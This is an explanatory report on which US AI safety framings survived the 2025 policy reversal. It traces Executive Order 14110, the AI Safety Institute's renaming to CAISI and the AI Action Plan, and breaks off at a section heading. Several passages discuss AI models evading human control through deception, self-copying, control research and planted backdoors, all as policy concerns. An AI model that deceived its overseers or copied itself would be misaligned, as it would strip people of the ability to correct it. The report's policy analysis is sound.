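# Which AI safety framings survived the 2025 United States policy reversal

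## How did US policy define the AI safety problem before 2025?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems behave in ways nobody intended. It became a major subject of United States federal policy in 2023. That October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the government's main AI safety policy, and within days his administration announced an AI Safety Institute to examine the most advanced models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed the institute, removing "safety" from its name.

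When a president revokes an order, the policy ends, but the view of the problem behind it may survive in other laws, an agency's habits or the next president's orders, sometimes under another name. Finding out whether this happened with AI safety requires knowing in some detail what that view was and where it came from.

### Framings and policy wins

In AI policy, a framing, which political scientists also call a problem definition, is a statement of which AI systems are the problem, what harm they may do and how, and what kind of remedy fits. A policy win is a rule, order, institution or budget that gives effect to a framing. The framing can survive even if a government repeals the policy win.

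In car safety, a new definition of the problem outlasted one of the rules based on it. For decades American officials treated road deaths mainly as the fault of drivers, which pointed to policing and driver education. In the 1960s campaigners persuaded Congress that the design of cars was killing people who could have survived their crashes, which pointed to rules for manufacturers. Under one such rule, new cars of the 1974 model year could not start until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress forbade regulators to require it. The idea that manufacturers must protect people in a crash survived, and in the 1990s Congress made airbags compulsory.

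The account of framing that scholars cite most often, Entman's *Framing* (1993), comes from the study of news. It describes framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. In Entman's account, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. American news coverage that used the Cold War frame did all four: it picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and recommended US support for the other side. Many frames do only some of these things, and what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

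Entman supports the claim that framing changes choices with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the program with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as leading to 400 deaths. Answering a hypothetical question alone differs greatly from drafting a law, and Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Similarly, a phrase in an executive order on AI is good evidence of what the drafters chose to write but much weaker evidence of what they, or anyone else, believed.

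The other classic account is Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). Stone argued that people turn a bad condition into a political problem by telling a story about its cause, and that the story they choose also determines who is blamed and who gets the power to fix it. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists Stone's four kinds of cause: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. A hurricane is an accidental cause. A company that knowingly causes harm, for example by putting profit ahead of controlling pollution, is an intentional one. A mechanical cause works through a device or an organization that carries out somebody's design, and an inadvertent cause is the unforeseen side effect of a deliberate action.

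AI policy contains several kinds of causal story. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan a weapon, the cause is intentional, although the developer's part in it may be inadvertent. If hiring software marks down women because of the records it learned from, the cause is inadvertent. An AI system that deceives the people in charge of it does not fit easily into Stone's scheme, because the harm comes through a machine that no longer carries out anyone's design. The party held responsible also differs: the terrorist in the first story, the employer in the second, and the company that trained the model in the third.

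### What an executive order can do

Most of the framings that AI safety advocates care about reached federal policy through an executive order, which is a weak basis for policy. An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). It can direct federal agencies, but it can bind private companies only as far as one of those sources of authority allows.

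Executive orders are attractive because they are easy to issue, but they are also easy to undo. As Richards notes, a later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order, and Congress can cancel the effect of one that relied on delegated power. Congress can also write an order into statute, which puts it out of a successor's reach. Otherwise, the policy can change with every election. For example, in 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush brought the policy back in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. Congress never wrote Executive Order 14110 into statute, so a later president could revoke it too.

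### The text of Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers far more than severe risks. Its central term for those risks is "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks; the large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

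To meet the definition, a model had to learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model predicts parts of the data instead of relying on human labels. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and be useful in many contexts. Finally, it had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

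The definition then gave three routes by which such a model might cause harm:

- The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- The second was powerful offensive cyber operations, by means of "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A model of this kind could find flaws in software and write the code to attack them, against many targets.
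- The third was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two routes concern people who misuse a model. The third is the order's version of loss of control, which means an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user in ways they cannot stop or correct. The order's wording is narrower because it covers a system that hides what it is doing but does not mention one that openly escapes correction.

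The last sentence of the definition also covered models whose developers had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities, so whether a model qualified depended on its underlying capabilities.

Nobody can apply a definition like this to a model that does not exist yet, and applying it to an existing model is hard, so the drafters added a cruder test for the duty to report. The Secretary of Commerce was to set technical conditions and keep them up to date. In the meantime, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a total known as training compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23. State legislators later used the 10^26 figure.

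Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of theoretical capacity, but a cluster of this size could still produce a reportable model in weeks.

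A developer above the line had to give the government three sorts of information:

- its training activities, current and planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights (the finished parameters, which are all that anyone needs to run a copy) and how the company secured them
- the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws, often by people who play the part of an attacker.

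The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The last item made the loss-of-control framing a small part of the reporting requirement.

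Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for national defense. In a separate part of the order, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The 10^26 figure also appears in that part.

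The reporting duty was binding but modest. Companies had to report results, but the order required no license to train or release a model and gave no official the power to stop a release. A developer could have found alarming capabilities, reported them and released the model the next day without violating the duty.

### Civil rights, workers and consumers

The order's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and weakened competition before national security. One of the eight principles that follow concerns safety and security, and others concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

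The principle on workers called for AI that does not undermine rights, worsen job quality or bring undue surveillance, and it named collective bargaining as one way for workers to share in the gains. The principle on civil rights listed "hiring to housing to healthcare" as areas where AI had already deepened discrimination. For consumers, the Federal Register text committed the government to enforcing existing law against fraud, unintended bias and infringements of privacy, especially in fields such as medicine, finance and education. Later sections gave agencies corresponding tasks: the Department of Labor was to publish principles for employers, the Attorney General was to report on AI in criminal justice, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development was to issue guidance on tenant-screening software.

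This definition of the problem differs in covering any AI system in use, however small. A program that sorts job applications may need a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations and still deny thousands of people an interview. The harm is already happening, so addressing it doesn't require forecasting what next year's models will do. The cause is mostly careless design or use, and the remedy is existing law with better guidance.

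The two definitions had unequal legal backing. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth noted in the National Law Review that much of the order directed federal agencies to act, but that it also directed private companies to share the results of red-team tests (*The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). That new duty on companies was part of the severe-risk framing. The civil rights and labor sections relied on statutes that Congress had passed long before and the president could not repeal, though agency guidance on how to apply them was easier to withdraw.

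The two definitions overlapped in a few places. The order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so on paper, testing for bias was as much a part of AI testing as testing for help with weapons.

### Where the definition came from

Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI", defined as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, from universities, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the rules would cover. The paper carries a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it.

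Their list of example dangers is close to the order's.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert could design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts could more easily design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation with little instruction from the user | Absent from the definition |
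| Cyber attack | Unprecedented offensive capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Powerful offensive operations through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The last row is the strongest evidence of a connection, because "through means of deception" is an odd phrase that two groups of writers are unlikely to have chosen separately. The shared dangers also appear in the same order, and an appendix to the paper gives 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold.

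This doesn't prove that the order's drafters worked from the paper, since the order gives no source for its definition and both texts may have drawn on something earlier. Anderljung and colleagues cite *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and others on how developers could test for dangerous capabilities. The safest conclusion is that the definition came from a fairly small community of researchers, company staff and policy specialists who were reading each other's drafts that year.

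The order does not explain why this class of models should need special treatment, but the paper gives three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly as developers train larger models, and may go unnoticed at first. It is hard to keep a model safe once it is in use, because people find ways around its safeguards. And models can spread quickly, through theft or open release, after which nobody can take them back. Unexpected capabilities explain the order's request for red-team results, unreliable safeguards explain why a model with safeguards still met the definition, and the risk of spread explains the questions about who held the weights.

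The authors were less confident about the compute threshold than later use of the number might suggest, and they made no definite recommendation. They liked a compute threshold because it is simple and objective, because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. They estimated that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more. The drawback is that algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and dangerous models may eventually fall below the threshold. They suggested that the threshold could be lowered by formula as efficiency rose. They also saw that someone could take an openly released model from just under the threshold and train it further. They considered a rule based on capability instead, which would cover only models likely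 to outperform the best model already shown to be safe, but they thought it too hard to predict which models those would be.

The order differed from the paper in three ways that mattered later. First, it left disinformation out of its definition of a dangerous model. Second, it added the lower threshold for biological models, although Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left narrow, specialized systems to more targeted rules. Third, it adopted only the milder remedies, standards and reports. The paper had also discussed a supervisory authority that could punish violations, and licenses for releasing and perhaps even developing frontier models. It held that a developer should not release a model that posed severe risks nobody could confidently reduce. The order included none of these stronger measures.

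The remedy also drew on voluntary commitments that the White House announced on July 21, 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased weights. The promises applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies said testing would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use, and a model's capacity to copy itself, as well as bias and discrimination. The order's interim list of test results to report closely follows the first part of this list, so some of what the companies had promised in July became mandatory in October.

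Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on November 1, 2023, two days after the order. That was too late for it to be one of the order's origins, though accounts of those origins sometimes include it. The declaration used "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models and traced the most serious risks to deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. The sentence that expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology also named disinformation. The declaration shows how far the definition had already spread, and it put the framing in an international document that an American president could not revoke.

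### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's order directed NIST to write guidance on testing and did not create a new body to do it. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on November 1, 2023, the day of the declaration, and the Department of Commerce placed it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. NIST develops measurements and standards that companies mostly follow by choice, and the institute could not demand a model from a company or fine anyone. The institute had no founding statute, so the next administration could change its name and mission without asking Congress.

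In July 2024, on Biden's 270-day deadline, the institute published draft guidance on managing the risk of misuse of "dual-use foundation models", a term it took from the order. In August it announced agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes the agreements' central term, under which the government would receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". For the first time, a US agency had a standing arrangement for pre-release testing, which examines a model's dangerous capabilities before the public or selected partners may use it.

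The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed no comparable agreements. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could not delay a release based on its findings.

The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published reports on both. They tested the models' capabilities in biology, cyber attack, and software and AI development, but did not test for discrimination. Whatever the order's definition of red-teaming allowed, the government's testers in practice focused on severe risks and left discrimination to civil rights and consumer agencies.

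### Five framings and what it would mean for them to survive

Five framings recur in these documents. The first is that governance should focus on the most capable general-purpose models. The second is that people may misuse these models for CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, and the third is that the models may escape human control. The fourth is that the problem is discrimination and other present harms from AI of any size. The fifth is that developers should test models and report the results before release. This last framing is a remedy, which is only one of the four parts of a frame in Entman's terms, but it deserves separate treatment because officials can keep a remedy while they change their minds about its purpose.

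At the end of 2024 the five stood as follows.

| Framing | Word or phrase in federal use | Definition | Remedy | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable general models | "Dual-use foundation model" | Broad training and ability at tasks that pose serious risks; 10^26 operations as an interim test | Reports to the Department of Commerce | Binding on companies, under the Defense Production Act |
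| CBRN and cyber misuse | The first two routes to harm | Weapons help for non-experts; automated cyber attack | Red-team tests and government evaluation tools | Binding as to reports of results |
| Loss of control | "Evasion of human control or oversight" | Deception or obfuscation by a model | Reports of any tests for self-copying | Binding as to those reports |
| Discrimination and other present harms | "Equity and civil rights"; worker and consumer protection | Unfair or harmful results from any AI system in use | Existing law and new agency guidance | Older statutes bound companies; the order bound agencies |
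| Testing and reporting before release | "Red-teaming" | A structured search for flaws | Company tests; access for the AI Safety Institute | Reports binding, access voluntary |

The columns also give four ways to check whether a framing survived, and they can give different answers. The first is whether officials still use the word. This is the easiest to check but the least reliable, since a government can keep "safety" and change its meaning, or drop the word and carry on as before. The second is whether the definition persists, so that a later text covers the same systems and the same routes to harm, even under another name. The third is whether the remedy persists, so that someone still examines models before release or collects reports on them. The fourth is whether anyone must comply. A requirement that becomes voluntary is weaker, though the framing behind it may be intact.

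It also matters whether a framing persisted without a break. If officials kept testing models for help with biological weapons throughout 2025, the likely explanation is that an institution had adopted the idea and built staff, contracts and habits around it. If the idea instead vanished from federal policy and came back a year later, after a frightening incident or a leap in what models could do, the event may have been the main cause, and people who had never read *Frontier AI Regulation* might have reached the same view. An event is a weaker explanation when a framing returns in the exact words of 2023, because it can revive a worry without supplying the wording or a number like 10^26.

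## What did the 2025 reversal remove, and what did it keep?

The reversal began when Trump revoked Biden's order and ended six months later with an AI Action Plan. The officials who carried it out used different legal tools against different targets, so some framings lost far more than others.

### The January orders

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The new order cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, listing the AI order fifty-ninth, between one on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening section attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason for cancelling the AI order. The revocation is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the White House had concluded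 that AI couldn't help build weapons.

Three days later, on January 23, Trump signed an order about AI itself, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Under the order, American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its stated policy is to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of the economy, national security and people's well-being. It applies to AI in general and does not single out any class of powerful models. The word "safe" appears only where the text cites the title of the earlier order, which Trump had just revoked.

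The complaint about social agendas fits the civil rights half of Biden's order much better than the half about severe risks, since testing whether an AI model can help with biological weapons promotes no social agenda. The other complaint, that Biden's policies were barriers to innovation, could apply to both halves.

Executive Order 14179 did not cancel everything agencies had done under Biden's order. It directed three White House officials, including the national security adviser, to review those actions and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those, as far as the law allowed. The order also gave the officials 180 days to write an action plan and the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

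### Which obligations ended

The main loss was the duty to report on large models and computing clusters. The Department of Commerce had begun to implement it in January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. That September the bureau proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have kept filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out.

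The government therefore got one round of answers. They described the industry as it stood in early 2024, and the bureau had to keep them confidential.

The legal power behind the survey survived. The Defense Production Act allows a president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce held that power under Executive Order 13603, a much older order that is not on Trump's list of revocations. A later Secretary of Commerce could probably have sent out another survey without asking Congress, but nobody was now required to, and there was no longer an official definition of the models to ask about.

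The planned reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies ended in a similar way. Biden had based them on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. In a March 2025 letter, included in the same White House document, Trump told House Speaker Mike Johnson that he had revoked Biden's order and that this emergency "remains in effect".

Export controls had a separate legal basis, so officials had to remove them separately. In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. The rule relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It capped chip exports to most countries but put almost no limits on those to eighteen allies. The rule outlasted Executive Order 14110 by almost four months.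 On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and replace it later, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

| Part of the old policy | Position in January 2025 | What the reversal did |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10^26 operations | One survey done; permanent rule proposed | Ended the duty |
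| Reports on large computing clusters | Part of the same proposed rule | Ended the duty |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Based on the 2015 cyber emergency | Ended Biden's instruction; kept the emergency |
| Controls on exports of chips and model weights | Rule issued under a 2018 statute | No effect until Commerce acted in May |
| Memos on federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | Replaced both memos |
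| AI Safety Institute | A unit of NIST with voluntary agreements | Kept the unit and renamed it in June |

The White House and FedScoop disagreed about how much the replacement memos changed. In the Action Plan, the White House (2025) wrote that the memos had reduced "onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* counted the government's approach to AI governance among what carried over from Biden.

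The institute could continue after the order was revoked because the order had not created it. It had already finished its draft guidance and first model tests, and its agreements with developers were voluntary. For severe risks, the reversal therefore removed the policy's requirements for companies but kept its voluntary arrangements. Without the required reports, the government would learn about a dangerous model only if the developer chose to share it or published information about it.

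### The Paris summit

On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, that his subject was "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The law firm Mintz summarized the speech's four priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): making American AI the standard for the world, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and ensuring that workers benefit.

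Two passages of the speech were less dismissive. Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a line quoted in an approving opinion article, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). He also warned that hostile foreign governments had used AI to strengthen their militaries, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and he promised to block these efforts (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The speech therefore still treated AI as dangerous in the hands of an enemy, and four months later the study of foreign AI became one of the renamed institute's main tasks.

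The United States also refused to sign the summit's declaration, which 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, accepted. The refusal is weak evidence of a rejection of AI safety, because the declaration was mainly about access to AI, labor markets, sustainability and international cooperation, and had little to do with severe risks. Laura Caroli wrote in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

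Some of the declaration's sharpest critics were AI safety advocates. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Britain, which also refused to sign, complained that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

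The word "safety" was also becoming less common outside Washington. President Emmanuel Macron of France chose "action" rather than safety as the theme of the Paris summit, and CSIS found that the concept of safety had nearly vanished from the official documents and that leaders played it down in their speeches. It remained common at the side events, where researchers discussed the first International AI Safety Report. Many of the companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to manage the risks of their most advanced models had done so by the time of the Paris summit, but none of them talked about it on the main stage.

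### New wording for the institute's partners

Next, in early March, NIST sent a new research agreement to the companies, universities and other groups in the AI Safety Institute's consortium. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told these partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

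NIST dropped "safety" and "fairness" together. Researchers who worked on weapons risks and those who worked on discrimination had often seen each other as rivals for attention, and Biden's order had kept their subjects mostly apart. But officials looking for ideology may have seen both terms as part of a single political program. Still, the new agreement is better evidence of a change in wording than of a change in testing, because a laboratory can study whether a model helps with a pathogen without calling the work AI safety.

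The institute's survival was uncertain in those months. In February, Fortune (2025) discussed the possibility that the administration would gut it, but noted that this would fit poorly with the views of the new Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at a confirmation hearing.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

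This makes little sense as a description of the institute, which had no power to regulate anyone. The next sentence of the statement was a promise that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The following day, Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

According to the statement, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards and be companies' main government contact for testing. The AI Safety Institute had already been doing nearly all of this, and FedScoop concluded that CAISI's primary role was "more or less the same".

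The institute's stated purpose changed. NIST (2024) had written that the institute existed to "advance the science of AI safety" and to address the risks of advanced AI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had also spoken of working with allied countries and of watermarking, or marking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. The June statement omits watermarking. Internationally, CAISI was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of AI standards.

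The statement also gave CAISI the task of comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and tracking the adoption of foreign models. A second task was to look for weaknesses and hostile influence in adversaries' systems, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows about it take control of a system or change what it does.

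Biden's order also mentioned covert behavior, describing a model that evades human control by deception. The danger there came from the model, whereas in Lutnick's statement it comes from a foreign company or government that planted the behavior on purpose. In Stone's terms, the statement replaced a cause that was hard to classify with an intentional one. The statement does not list loss of control in the old sense, where an American model deceives its American developer.

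Nuclear and radiological weapons are not on the list either. The omission may mean little, since the words "such as" introduce the three risks as examples. Much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is also classified, while CAISI's evaluations were to be unclassified.

### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. The first part praises the revocation of Executive Order 14110. It says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which implies that the order had not itself created one.

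The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section near its end on evaluating national security risks in frontier models. It says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to the plan, American companies are ahead, so the dangers of their models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations in partnership with the developers and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

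The plan's view of the problem is very close to that of *Frontier AI Regulation* and Biden's order. It singles out the most capable models, predicts new dangers as they improve, names the same kinds of misuse and has the government test for them. Biden's drafters wanted testing mainly because of what users might do with an American model, but the plan also uses it to learn about future foreign models.

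The biosecurity section proposes one of the few compulsory measures. All institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It would apply to laboratories and require nothing of AI developers, but it addresses the same fear, that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

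Loss of control appears in the plan only indirectly, in a section on research. "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", the White House wrote, and developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The drafters recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would study three subjects:

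- interpretability, or how a model arrives at its output
- AI control systems, which in safety research usually means ways to keep a model within limits even if it tries to get around them
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail.

AI safety researchers had worked on these subjects for years. The plan funds this work because unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other settings "where lives are at stake", whereas Biden's order addressed the risk that a model might escape its operators' control. The same research could help with both problems, but a program aimed at reliability could end once models worked well enough for the military, even if nobody had shown that they would accept correction.

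The plan broke more clearly with earlier thinking on open release. Anderljung and colleagues had listed open release as one way a dangerous model could spread and become impossible to recall. The plan called for the government to create "a supportive environment for open models" and left the decision to release a model to its developer. It kept the concern about theft and recommended that agencies help companies protect their AI from hackers and disloyal employees.

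| Subject | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | CAISI statement, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of the definition of a dangerous model | Among the "demonstrable risks" | Reason to test frontier models |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the definition | Not mentioned | Reason to test frontier models |
| Cyberattack | Part of the definition | Among the "demonstrable risks" | Reason to test frontier models |
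| Loss of control | Part of the definition | Not mentioned | Research on control, for the sake of reliability |
| Foreign AI | Planned reports on foreign cloud customers | Evaluation of adversaries' systems | Evaluation of adversaries' systems |
| Developers' part in testing | Must report results | May agree to tests | May agree to tests |

The plan is a set of recommendations, so it did not bind developers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the sections on frontier models and interpretability but warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. Groups that usually disagree about regulation also supported the sections. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed the emphasis on evaluating frontier models in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Americans for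 Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors more oversight, made a similar judgment in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* and saw many of the provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus.

### Is "security" the same problem as "safety"?

People who saw continuity could point to the tasks that survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson's group wanted Congress to give CAISI more money and authority, so it had a reason to stress what Republicans and Democrats had in common.

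The Biden administration had already described the problem in terms of security, which is better evidence for continuity. The Defense Production Act concerns national defense, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had to justify each of its questions on that ground. In its 2024 proposal, the bureau argued that the military needed reliable AI because a failure could kill people, and that the country had to prepare for enemies who used AI to develop weapons. It gave the same justification for requesting the results of self-replication tests, the item closest to loss of control. Most of CAISI's list of tasks seems to follow from that proposal and the institute's test reports.

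But security is arguably a narrower idea, because it usually assumes an enemy. A security agency looks for terrorists, hackers and hostile states, and has less reason to look at a model that causes unintended harm. The omission of loss of control from the June statement fits this pattern.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow the work further. If dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, as *Frontier AI Regulation* argued, an agency that waits for someone to demonstrate a risk may start too late. But the word can also be read more mildly, to mean that CAISI would study risks it could measure and demonstrate through testing. The Action Plan's reference to novel risks "in the near future" supports this milder reading.

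Critics also said the plan left out more distant dangers. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) objected that the plan ignored artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Viewpoint* expected both to make AI systems even harder to understand. This is a fair criticism of the plan but weak evidence of a reversal, because Executive Order 14110 did not use either term.

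Britain's government had not revoked anything, but days after the Paris summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", as quoted in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* (Tech Policy Press). Fortune reported that it would also stop working on disinformation. Two governments with different politics thus made nearly the same change within four months, and both separated severe risks from social harms. Britain may have wanted to please Washington, although its government denied that the Trump administration had influenced its decision in Paris. The phrase "the most serious risks" also left more room for loss of control than Lutnick's list did.

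For weapons and cyberattacks, the case for continuity is stronger, because the dangers, models and testing methods all stayed nearly the same. For loss of control, the change of name came with a narrower view of the problem, at least in the June statement. The largest practical change, which neither side of this dispute over words captures, was the end of a federal reporting requirement. In 2024, a developer whose tests showed that a very large new model could help with a biological weapon would have had to report the results to the government, before or after releasing it. By August 2025, no federal AI rule required that report.

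## What has the renamed AI Safety Institute done since?

For about a year after the federal reporting duty ended, CAISI published detailed test results and signed up more companies. In 2026 it lost two directors in three months, and White House officials restricted what it could publish.

### Tests of Chinese models

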